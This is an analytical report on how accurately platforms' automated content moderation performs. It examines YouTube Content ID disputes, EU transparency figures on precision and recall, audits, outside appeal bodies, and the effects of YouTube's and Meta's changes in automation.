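### YouTube's copyright disputes

YouTube's Content ID system provides a longer record. Software made over 99% of its claims in the second half of 2023, according to Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, the system processed 2.5 billion claims that year. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.4% of those disputes.

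The dispute rate has barely changed since YouTube first published such figures. In the first half of 2021, uploaders disputed 0.5% of claims and won 60% of the disputes, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. The success rate rose to 70% in 2024, then fell back.

A tiny dispute rate could mean that nearly all claims are right and the few people with a grievance speak up, or that most people with a grievance stay silent. The published figures fit both explanations equally well. Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes in 2025. Assuming all of those claims were wrong, the share of wrong claims would be 0.35% if every wrongly affected uploader had filed a dispute, and about 7%, or 173 million claims, if only one in twenty had.

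The high success rate is a reason to doubt the more optimistic explanation. It suggests that people tend to dispute only when they are fairly confident, because if disputing were easy and safe, many people would probably try it with weak cases and lose. Some of the less confident people who don't dispute are probably right too. Uploaders who challenged the rejection of their first dispute won 75% of the time, so some of those who gave up after the first rejection might also have won.

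Disputing a claim also carries a risk, because an uploader who has lost only a video's advertising revenue could lose the video itself. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the claimant judges the dispute first and has 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or issue a removal request. Discussing the 2021 figures, EFF argued that users' staying on YouTube doesn't show that they are content with the system, because unhappy users have nowhere comparable to take their videos.

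Many uploaders may not care enough to object. For over 90% of Content ID claims, the copyright holder takes the advertising revenue and leaves the video online, which costs the uploader little if the video would not have earned much. Uploaders object more often when they lose the video. They challenged 9.9% of removals requested through YouTube's public web form, nearly twenty times the rate for Content ID. But part of that gap must come from false claims being more common on the web form, because YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of its requests to be probable false claims of ownership.

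People may appeal far more often when they lose a whole account. In the second half of 2025, Snap disabled 245,643 accounts worldwide over child sexual exploitation and abuse, and received 130,139 appeals against account locks under that rule. If both figures cover the same kind of action, there was more than one appeal for every two accounts.

For these reasons, well over 0.35% of Content ID claims are probably wrong, but 0.35% isn't a strict minimum. TorrentFreak notes that uploaders typically win because the claimant gives way or misses the deadline, so the claim may still have been valid. If both sides persist to the last stage, YouTube restores the video and the copyright holder has to go to court to get it removed. In 2025, 10,698 claims got that far, and fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit. Nearly all of those uploaders kept their videos online without an independent decision on whether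 the claim was valid.

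## The accuracy figures platforms publish for their automation

Platforms in the EU must now report accuracy, precision and recall, which could in principle also reflect mistakes that nobody contested. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* collects the first results for eight platforms, covering the second half of 2025. The last column of the table is the most important. It is calculated from the other three and does not appear in the platforms' reports.

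| July to December 2025 | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | at most about 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | at most about 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
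| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

Taken at face value, the published figures show that Facebook's software is rarely wrong when it removes a post but misses almost half of violations. For every 100 correct removals, it makes about 4 wrongful ones and misses 92 violating posts, while Instagram's makes 3 and misses 37. A high threshold for removal would produce this pattern. Some of the missed posts may have been removed later, after a user's report or a human review, so the platform's overall recall may be higher than its software's.

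YouTube's figures for user content, an accuracy of 99% and a recall close to zero, are compatible. Suppose the software checks 1,000,000 items, of which 10,800 break the rules. With a recall of 0.15%, it removes 16 of those and misses 10,784. With a precision of 86%, it also removes about 3 items that follow the rules. That is 10,787 mistakes in a million decisions, or an accuracy of 98.92%. Software that never removed anything would make 10,800 mistakes and also have an accuracy of 98.92%.

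### Which items did the platforms test?

The same arithmetic also works backwards, from the three published figures to the share of violating items among those tested. For each violating item, the software makes on average (1 − recall) misses and recall × (1 − precision) / precision wrongful removals. Dividing the overall error rate by the sum of these gives the base rate:

share of violating items = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

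For TikTok, this is 0.082 / (0.062 + 0.023), or about 96%. The method assumes that all three figures describe the same items and use the standard definitions.

TikTok must have calculated its figures on a set of items that were nearly all violations, such as the ones it had removed, because nobody thinks that 96% of what people post on TikTok breaks its rules. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* fits this. It says that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that 97.6% of those decisions were later confirmed as accurate. If "violating content" means the violations that TikTok found, its recall is the share of them that software removed without human help, and violations that nobody found would not count as misses.

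X and Pinterest probably used a similar set, since their figures imply that about three quarters of the items broke the rules. Facebook's and Instagram's figures are consistent with a test on ordinary content, where violations are rare. Ranking the platforms by recall would therefore be a mistake. Facebook comes second to last, but that may be because it counted misses that TikTok and X left out.

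Snapchat reported 84% accuracy, 94% precision and 95% recall, but these figures cannot all describe the same decisions. With that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least 89.6%, even if the test included no harmless posts that the software had correctly left alone. Snapchat must have calculated the figures on different sets of items or averaged them in different ways.

YouTube's 0.15% may not be a recall figure. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the half-year before the common template, instead gives a "Violative View Rate" for YouTube. This is the share of views that went to videos that broke the rules, which YouTube estimates by having reviewers judge the videos in a sample of views. In the second quarter of 2025, the rate was 0.14–0.15% worldwide, which matches the later recall figure. If YouTube put this rate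 in the recall column, 0.15% would be a good result rather than a terrible one.

People confirm many of the software's detections on YouTube, so another possible explanation is that the company counted a violation as caught only when no person was involved. We can't tell from the numbers alone which explanation is right, and *Disarranged Harmonization* says only that the gap between user content and ads makes the figures hard to interpret.

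TikTok's precision figure is also hard to reconcile with its appeals. A precision of 97.6% means that 2.4% of automated removals were wrong, but TikTok reversed about 2.8% of all its reported decisions in the same period. The two figures are compatible if at least about 13% of the reversals were not admissions of error. Some of the reversed decisions were made by people, so the precision figure doesn't cover them. TikTok may also have calculated its precision from appeals, which would make the comparison circular.

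Meta publishes a worldwide figure that sounds much better than any of these. Less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter was removed incorrectly, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). That is a percentage of everything people posted, including the vast majority of posts, which Meta took no action on. In the quarter for which Meta first published this figure, it removed less than 1% of all content, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). These figures fit a precision of about 99%, if Meta removed 0.9% of all content, including 0.01% wrongly, but also a precision of 50%, if it removed 0.18%, including 0.09% wrongly. In the following quarter, Meta reported that the number of false positives rose by over 100%, and even a doubling could leave the headline figure below 0.1%.

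### What the law leaves open

A preparatory version of the Commission's template asked only for an accuracy rate and an error rate, as Wei and colleagues noted. The final version also asks for precision and recall "for automatically removed content", along with a description of the method. But recall depends on violations that the software did not remove, so each platform still has to decide which other content to count. That may be why the implied base rates in the table run from 1% to 96%.

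The rules also do not specify how a platform should determine whether a decision was correct. Agarwal and colleagues identify three bases that the text allows: the share of decisions that nobody successfully appealed, a sample of decisions that reviewers judge again, or a description with no measurement. Google used something close to each in its report for the first half of 2025.

For Google Maps, people judged a random sample of all user contributions, and the software's decisions were correct in 88% of cases. The 95% confidence interval ran from 81% to 92%, about what a simple random sample of 130 items would give. Accuracy varied by language, from 72% in Maltese to 94% in Norwegian and Greek. The intervals for Maltese and Norwegian do not overlap, so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

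Google used appeals to measure the accuracy of its automation on Google Shopping. It overturned fewer than 0.05% of automated actions, but users had appealed fewer than 0.07%, so the low overturn rate is weak evidence that the software was nearly perfect. Google granted 71% of the appeals it closed in that period.

For spam detection in Google Search, the report gives a "typical precision" of about 99% but doesn't describe a test, so outsiders can't check the figure.

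Agarwal and colleagues point out that basing accuracy figures on appeals costs almost nothing, because the platform already has the records, whereas re-reviewing samples is a recurring expense. A platform that wants to save money therefore has a reason to choose the appeals-based figure, which appeals can never contradict. Because platforms must describe their method, readers should at least be able to see which one a platform chose.

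Since the rules do not require a target either, TikTok's precision of 97.6% can't count as a failure, whatever the company was aiming for.

### The case for precision and recall

Before the template required both precision and recall, Wei and colleagues argued, partly on legal grounds, that "accuracy" should be read as those two measures. The EU's AI Act also uses the word "accuracy" without defining it, and the expert guidelines that inspired the Act warn that accuracy may not be the most appropriate measure for every application. In moderation, a wrongful removal interferes with someone's freedom of expression, while a missed piece of hate speech affects someone's right not to suffer discrimination. A single accuracy figure combines these errors, whereas separate figures for precision and recall would show which one a platform chose to tolerate when it set its threshold.

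A crude filter that removes any comment containing one of ten words illustrates the problem with accuracy figures. It was nearly 95% accurate on about 1.7 million comments from news sites. But it caught only a third of the toxic comments, and 42% of the comments it removed were harmless.

Requiring precision and recall still leaves two choices open. The first is whether to judge posts by the law or by the platform's own rules. Wei and colleagues consider the platform's rules more practical, because moderators already have instructions for applying them, while many legal definitions would be hard to turn into instructions for people without legal training. The second is which content to test, such as everything visible on the platform or only the posts that users reported as illegal. Wei and colleagues suggest that counting views may make more sense than counting posts on Snapchat, where most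 content is private.

To show that the measurement is feasible, researchers estimated what share of personal attacks moderators had removed in six Reddit communities. The share was at most 10% in r/politics and at most 84% in r/legaladvice. These are upper limits because the calculation treats every removed comment as a personal attack. The r/legaladvice figure is probably much too high, since moderators there also remove many comments for being off topic. People made some of the removals, so the figures do not describe Reddit's software alone.

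The main practical objection is the amount of human review required. If one in a thousand of the items left up is a violation, reviewers must judge about 96,000 random items to estimate that rate to within 20%. Sorting the items by suspicion first reduced the work by 15% to 42% in the Reddit communities, but a platform that must report on 24 languages would still have a large number of items to review.

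Having software judge the sample would be much cheaper. Meta has announced that it is using AI to help measure how common violations are and that its next reports will reflect this. Wei and colleagues warn that relying only on a classifier biases the estimate, because the classifier makes mistakes. The danger is greatest when the measuring software resembles the software being tested, since both may miss the same posts.

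### Reports that disagree with the public database

A precision figure for automated removals is useful only if one knows which removals were automated. The platforms' reports often differ from the EU's public database on this point.

X is the most extreme case. It marked nearly all its database entries for late 2025 as involving no automation, yet reported acting on nearly all of the content the day it appeared. The researchers call this implausible. Almost all the entries also describe the content as synthetic media. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) had already found no delay between publication and moderation in any of X's 628,000 entries from March to October 2024. X's own transparency report is much more detailed, and the researchers suspect that separate teams produce the report and the database entries.

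Meta's records conflict in a similar way. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labeled no database entries as fully automated. Pinterest's report also shows far more full automation than its database entries do. For YouTube ads, the report and the database show nearly the same number of decisions but very different numbers of automated ones.

The number of decisions often differs too, for other platforms as well as Snapchat. The table compares decisions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules.

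| July to December 2025 | In the platform's report | In the public database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |
| YouTube, user content | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |
| X | 20.9 million | none |

The differences for decisions that followed a legal notice are just as large and sometimes in the opposite direction. Snapchat reported 2,961 such actions, but the database contains 1.76 million. The platforms may have counted different things under the same label, so these gaps don't prove that anyone hid decisions. As *Disarranged Harmonization* acknowledges, the comparison also can't detect decisions that are missing from both sources.

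Platforms also left out many of the accuracy figures the law requires for each language. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Snapchat said it generally does not track the language of content. A weak result in a minority language barely affects the national average, so country figures can hide differences like the one Google found on Maps.

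### What the auditors checked

Yearly independent audits found gaps in the platforms' reporting. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services. On the general duty to publish transparency reports, 22% of the audit opinions were negative, down from 31% a year earlier. Auditors commented that some reports lacked accuracy and error rates for automation, and that some published figures did not match the platform's internal data. Others noted that accuracy figures for each language were missing.

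These findings concern whether the required figures existed, matched the platform's data and had a documented method. None of the findings KPMG lists under transparency reporting is about whether the software judged posts correctly. The law requires a platform to publish an accuracy figure but sets no minimum accuracy, so an auditor can approve the platform's reporting without looking at any removed posts.

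The audits are also structured around legal compliance. In YouTube's first audit report, Google asserts that the service complied with the DSA's requirements "in all material respects", apart from a list of exceptions. A platform could truthfully say this whether its automation had a recall of 95% or 5%.

It is also hard to tell how thorough the checks were. KPMG found that only some auditors specified their testing approach for each duty. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors gave no overall opinion because so many Commission investigations were still open. X received no negative opinion on any individual duty, despite the database entries described above.

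None of these audits could have covered the figures in the first table. Google's second audit, for example, ran to 31 May 2025, according to the title of its response to the auditors, and the first harmonised figures start in July. The next round of audits is the first that could test those figures.

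## What outside reviewers found

The certified out-of-court dispute bodies, unlike the auditors, judge whether particular posts broke the platforms' rules. *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) reports that nine of them belong to a common network. Hughes runs one of the nine, Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest.

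A dispute begins when a user fills in a short online form. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026), staff check that the case is one the centre can handle and then ask the platform for the content. This may be a removed post, a reported post that the platform left up or, for a suspended account, the last post that led to the suspension. Reviewers then decide, with reference to human rights, whether the platform correctly applied its own rules and their exceptions. The platform must engage in good faith, but the decision does not bind it. Decisions took 65 days on average.

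Two disputes about suspended TikTok accounts had opposite results. A user in the Netherlands had praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment, and the reviewers agreed with TikTok that the post promoted violence. TikTok had suspended the account of a user from Romania for hate speech, but the reviewers found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok followed their recommendation to restore it and remove the strike against the account.

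### Rulings without any content to review

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026. About 12,400 were eligible, and the centre made about 10,200 decisions. In 72% of those decisions, the platform had not supplied the content within 30 days, so the centre ruled for the user by default. It reviewed the content in only 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them.

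| Subject of the dispute | Eligible disputes | Default rulings | Decisions after review | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | over 5,000 | about 5,000 | under 150 | 35% |
| Removed content | about 2,000 | about 1,200 | 591 | 52% |
| Content left up | nearly 5,000 | about 1,100 | 2,160 | 63% |
| All, including a few pages and groups | 12,400 | 7,378 | 2,907 | 59% |

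The number of default rulings on suspensions is an estimate, obtained by subtracting the other kinds from the total.

A default ruling shows only that the platform sent nothing, but the centre's chart labels these rulings "overturned". Counting them that way gives an overturn rate of 88%. If the platforms had supplied all the content, the reviewers might have overturned between 17% and 88% of the decisions.

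Default rulings are much less common for content left up, partly because the centre's reviewers can open the link that the user provided. Only the platform can supply a removed post or the history of a suspended account.

Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes told the centre that they could not find the content, or sent only the user's profile text. They also argued that EU law gives users no right to such a review when they were suspended for repeatedly sharing violating content. The centre disputes this. Some of the gaps may have a more innocent explanation, because platforms had banned most of these accounts for breaking rules about accounts rather than content, and such a ban may not rest on any single post.

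The 35% overturn rate for suspensions therefore covers less than 3% of eligible cases, and the platforms largely determined which cases those were. If platforms found evidence more easily when a ban was justified, the overturn rate would be higher among the missing cases, but whether that happened can't be determined from these figures. The centre also doesn't accept disputes about child sexual abuse material, so its decisions can't be used to check the kind of accusation that led Snap to disable so many accounts.

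### Mistakes in both directions

Outside disputes contain far more evidence about misses than the platforms' internal appeals do. The table shows how many decisions Appeals Centre Europe overturned under each rule, counting only cases where it reviewed the content.

| Rule | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave content up overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted goods and services | 65 of 100 (65%) | 0 of 19 |
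| Dangerous organisations and individuals | 22 of 36 (61%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| Violence and crime | 12 of 20 (60%) | 138 of 183 (75%) |
| Fraud and scams | 19 of 33 (58%) | 36 of 45 (80%) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 10 of 18 (56%) | none listed |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 111 of 229 (48%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Hate speech | 35 of 77 (45%) | 1,006 of 1,433 (70%) |
| Violent and graphic content | 6 of 14 (43%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
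| Harassment and bullying | 17 of 40 (43%) | 29 of 79 (37%) |
| Misinformation | 0 of 12 | 96 of 310 (31%) |

Many of these samples are too small to support a ranking. Even if the 20 removals for violence and crime were a random sample, 12 overturned decisions would be consistent with a long-run overturn rate anywhere from 39% to 78%. The samples for restricted goods and nudity are larger, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between their rates of 65% and 48%.

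For restricted goods, the reviewers found many wrongful removals and no misses. This would fit a removal threshold that is too low, and raising it might help. For violence and for fraud, the reviewers overturned more than half of the removals and more than half of the decisions to leave content up. A single change of threshold could not fix both kinds of error. The table combines platforms, so it's also possible that one is too strict and another too lenient.

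Hate speech accounts for two-thirds of the reviewed decisions to leave content up. Excluding it lowers the overturn rate for these decisions from 63% to 48%. The overturn rate for reported hate speech is 58% on YouTube, 61% on Facebook, 74% on Instagram and 83% on TikTok.

### Who chose the disputes

Many of the hate speech disputes came from organisations that look for violations systematically. Three of them, digiQ in Slovakia, the "NEVER AGAIN" Association in Poland and Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium, submitted more than 1,000 of the disputes in which Appeals Centre Europe reviewed content that platforms had left up, nearly half the total. The reviewers overturned the platform's decision in 84% of digiQ's disputes, 64% of the Polish group's and 67% of the Belgian group's.

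These organisations want to demonstrate failures, so they have an incentive to submit posts that clearly break the rules. A group that submitted only clear violations would win every dispute, even if the platform missed very few. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, the non-profit Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. The centre had reviewed 20 by the time of its report and overturned Meta's decision in all of them. These decisions show that Instagram left up comments that its own rules plainly forbid, but they don't show that it gets every report of racism wrong.

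People who challenge a removal are just as unrepresentative. Some have already lost an internal appeal, while others came straight to the centre, and the published totals don't separate the two groups. If the platform's internal review works well, it corrects the obvious mistakes, and the outside body gets mostly harder cases. If few users know outside review exists, mainly the most determined will use it. Either way, a 49% overturn rate for TikTok's removals doesn't contradict the company's claim that 97.6% of its automated removals are correct. The centre reviewed only 83 of TikTok's many millions of removals.

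For the same reason, outside rulings are not very useful as a minimum count of errors. In a year, the centre overturned 306 removals on three of the world's largest platforms, too few to exceed an allowed error rate of even 0.01%.

An overturned decision is also weaker evidence of error here than in an internal appeal, because the platform hasn't admitted a mistake. Hughes says platforms have carried out the centre's decisions in many cases. But of the more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three organisations, the centre knows of only a handful that platforms followed. The platforms rejected the rest or did not reply. Some of those refusals may reflect a reasonable disagreement about what a rule means, but outsiders can't tell when the platform gives no reason.

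The results are harder still to apply to automation, because the centre's figures do not distinguish decisions made by software from those made by people. A reported post may have stayed up because a classifier gave it a low score, because a moderator misread it or because nobody looked at it. The centre says that most of digiQ's disputes concerned Slovak hate speech that automated filters had missed or that the platform had never assessed. Those two failures need different remedies, since a better classifier won't help if the platform ignores the report.

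The European Commission reported that in the first half of 2025 all the dispute bodies together reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases. The Commission did not say in its announcement how it counted default rulings or how many cases concerned content left up. The 52% rate is well above the 30% for internal appeals, but different people brought the two sets of cases, so the gap doesn't show that outside reviewers are more generous.

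### The Oversight Board's cases

Meta also funds an outside body, the Oversight Board, which selected its first cases in 2020. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, as the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* explains. The table draws on Tribune Online's *Meta receives more than a million appeals over removed posts* for the first year, Gizmodo (2023) for 2022, and the Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) and *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

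| Period | Appeals received | Decisions published | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | about 1.1 million | 20 | 70% |
| 2022 | over 1 million | 12 | 75% |
| 2023 | 398,597 | 53 | about 90% |
| 2024 | 558,235 | 65 | not stated |

Meta's moderation did not necessarily get worse in 2023. That year, the Oversight Board began publishing summary decisions. The Board's *H2 2023 Transparency Report* (2024) describes these as cases where Meta had already reversed itself after the Board brought the post to its attention. They always count as overturned and made up 29 of the 53 decisions. Without them, the Board overturned 18 or 19 of 24 decisions, or between 75% and 80%, about the same share as before.

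The Oversight Board's *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024) calls for cases that raise important issues, affect many people and can set a precedent, so the cases are not a random sample of appeals. Automated enforcement is one of the Board's priorities. Staff filter the appeals and read some of them to draw up a longlist, from which a committee of Board members chooses a shortlist. In 2023, the Board published about one decision for every 7,500 appeals.

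Meta's response to the shortlist is more informative than the Board's own overturn rate. Gizmodo reported that Meta concluded it had been wrong about 32 (64%) of the 50 posts shortlisted in 2022. Meta had let those decisions stand until an outsider asked about them. In these cases the company itself admitted error, unlike in most of the decisions overturned at Appeals Centre Europe. But the shortlist consists of unusual and important cases, so the 64% doesn't show how often Meta's rejected appeals deserved to succeed.

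The Board's own reversals of Meta's decisions are harder to count as errors by Meta, because the Board judges those decisions against the company's values and human rights commitments as well as its content rules. In one case, the Board used an exception for newsworthy content to restore a post showing the assassination of a Mexican mayoral candidate. Software that removed such a post might have applied the ordinary rule correctly.

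The Board corrects both wrongful removals and failures to remove harmful content (misses). It has restored posts about breast cancer, and it has ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's then prime minister threatened his opponents with violence. But Gizmodo reported that 92% of the appeals in 2022 asked Meta to restore content or an account, so the Board's cases provide much less evidence about misses than the EU disputes do.

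Reviewers can learn how an error happened by investigating a single post in detail, but not from an overturn rate. In a case from Colombia, a human reviewer had wrongly judged that a cartoon about police violence broke the rules. Meta added the cartoon to a bank of banned images, and its software then automatically removed copies. The Oversight Board warns that such a mistake can affect thousands or even millions of posts. Meta has since set up a team to manage the banks and a system to detect when they contain a lot of harmless content. The Board also asked Meta to explain how certain a classifier must be before it can remove a post without human review, but Meta has not fully complied.

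### Random review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Neither record shows what would happen if reviewers checked decisions at random instead of waiting for complaints. The US government's Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputes over veterans' benefits, mostly for disability, did this for years using its own staff. Before its judges issued their decisions, the Board randomly selected 5–10% of the drafts for quality review. Staff attorneys looked for legal errors and wrote to the judge about any they found, so the judge could correct the draft.

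A veteran who disagreed with the final decision could appeal to a court, which could send the case back, or "remand" it. Because drafts were selected for review at random, the reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have been equally sound at the start. If the review had removed many errors, the court should have remanded a smaller share of the reviewed decisions. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 and found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or remands. The estimates were precise, so a lack of data doesn't explain the result.

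The body told Congress and the public that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), when quality reviewers had found no error and the veteran appealed, the court still sent the case back nearly three-quarters of the time. This contrast is weaker evidence of error than it seems, because veterans choose which decisions to appeal and the court may object to a poor explanation rather than a wrong result. The comparison between reviewed and unreviewed cases is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on who appeals more readily.

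The researchers blame the purpose of the review. The same team had to find errors and produce the accuracy figure, and every error it recorded lowered that figure. In a companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue that the program served to reassure Congress with an appearance of accuracy. Ames had been chief of the review office.

The definition of an error was still narrow years later. In *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony for the US Government Accountability Office, Curda (2023) explains that reviewers looked only for "undebatable" errors. Most of the review attorneys and their chief had to agree before they could tell the judge about an error, and the judge was free to ignore them. Over three fiscal years, the court sent back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed, often because the decisions were inadequately explained.

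Platforms report a precision of 96% or more, while outside reviewers overturn about half of the removals they examine. The disputed removals may be wrong far more often than average, or the platforms' own auditors may be too lenient. A platform whose auditors record only blatant mistakes could publish a high precision figure even if it removes just as many harmless posts. The study doesn't show that platforms count their errors this way, or that second reviews never work. Outside reviewers could tell the two explanations apart only by judging a random sample of removals.

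## What happened when platforms changed how much they automate

When a platform changes its automation at a known date, outsiders can compare its errors before and after. YouTube automated more in 2020, when it sent reviewers home because of the pandemic. Meta automated less in 2025 and then more in 2026. The rules, the content and the ways of counting changed over the same periods, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of automation. But unlike figures from a single period, they can show which kind of error grew when a company changed how much it automated.

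### YouTube in 2020

YouTube's software normally flags suspicious videos for people to review, and the reviewers clear millions of them every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). With far fewer reviewers available during the pandemic, the company let the software remove videos that nobody had looked at, knowing that some would be harmless. The alternative it saw was to remove only what the remaining staff had time to check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube says it "accepted a lower level of accuracy" to catch as much as possible.

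The second quarter of 2020 was the first full quarter under this arrangement. The table uses counts from YouTube's enforcement report, as given in Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | about half as many | 11.4 million |
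| Videos removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Overturn rate | 25% | 50% |
| Reversal share | about 0.7% | 1.4% |

Removals doubled, but reinstatements almost quadrupled. The obvious explanation is that the software removed more harmless videos, as YouTube had expected. YouTube also gave no strikes (penalties that can cost a creator their channel) for most videos it removed without human review, so people whose videos did break the rules had less reason to appeal. That would raise the overturn rate even if the software made no more mistakes, but it would not produce almost four times as many reinstatements. People with harmless videos also had less reason to appeal, so wrongful removals may have risen even more than reinstatements.

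YouTube also put extra staff on appeals, so it may have settled more of them within the quarter. From June 2020, its appeals total excluded appeals against actions other than removals, such as age restrictions, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. If the first-quarter figure still included those, appeals against removals rose more than the table shows. These changes affect the size of the increase but probably not its direction, since the company said it was removing more harmless videos.

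The number of wrongful removals is unknown because people appealed fewer than 3% of removals. If one in ten people with a wrongly removed video appealed and won, YouTube wrongly removed about 1.6 million videos that quarter, or 14% of all removals.

What YouTube gained is even less clear. Removals for violent extremism more than tripled, but that number includes both extra violations caught and extra mistakes. YouTube's post does not estimate how many violations the cautious option would have missed, so we can't tell whether the trade was worthwhile. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) puts the share of removals that began with software at 95%, but that figure doesn't help either. Software had long done much of the detecting, and YouTube's change was to have fewer people check what it found.

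The company did limit the harm from its mistakes. It withheld strikes, and although it accepted more errors in removing videos, it apparently did not become much more willing to remove whole channels. It removed about 2 million channels in each of the two quarters, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

As reviewers returned to work, YouTube assigned them to the areas where they would make the most difference. In the second quarter of 2022, it removed over 4.4 million videos, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022*. Removals had not stayed at their 2020 level, but they also vary for other reasons. YouTube had removed 9 million videos in the second quarter of 2019, before the pandemic.

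### Meta in 2025

Meta moved the other way in January 2025 and cut back on automation. Zuckerberg said that its filters would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, and that for lesser ones the company would wait for a user's report, as Tech Policy Press recounts. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company audited its automated systems and turned off the ones that made too many mistakes until it could improve them. It also raised thresholds and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. Meta estimated that in December 2024, the month before the change, one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, not counting its actions against large spam attacks.

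Meta's removals fell from nearly 2.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to about 1.6 billion in the next quarter, according to Particle.news' *Meta’s Free-Expression Shift Slashes Content Takedowns as Harmful Posts Increase*. This total is a poor measure of the policy change. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million and its removals of fake accounts from 1.4 billion to 1 billion. If the total includes both, they explain nearly all of the drop. Removals for hateful content, which are more relevant, fell to 3.4 million on Facebook, the lowest figure since 2018. But Meta had also relaxed its rules on hate speech, so some of the posts it left up no longer broke them.

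The next table shows Meta's statements about its mistakes alongside its figures for one kind of harmful content. Prevalence is the estimated share of all views that went to rule-breaking content.

| Quarter | Meta's measure of mistakes | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change in prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 10–20% of removals in December | 0.06–0.07% | |
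| Q1 2025 | US mistakes down by half | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | US mistakes down by over 75% | increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | Precision over 90% on Facebook, over 87% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | Unchanged, apart from a brief doubling caused by a bug | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
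| Q2 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

#### Did the software get better?

Meta's measure of mistakes changed from report to report. The early figures count mistakes in the United States, while the later ones give worldwide precision. The number of wrongful removals can fall because the systems become more accurate or because they remove less. Meta acknowledges in *False Positive Volume* (2025) that this number rises and falls with the amount of enforcement. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argued that the 2025 improvement came largely from looking for fewer violations.

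Meta's own numbers support SMEX. According to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, the company said in late 2025 that weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 90% worldwide since January. Over roughly the same period, the share of removals that were wrong went from 10–20% to about 10%, so it halved at best. Removals must therefore have fallen by at least 80% for mistakes to fall by 90%.

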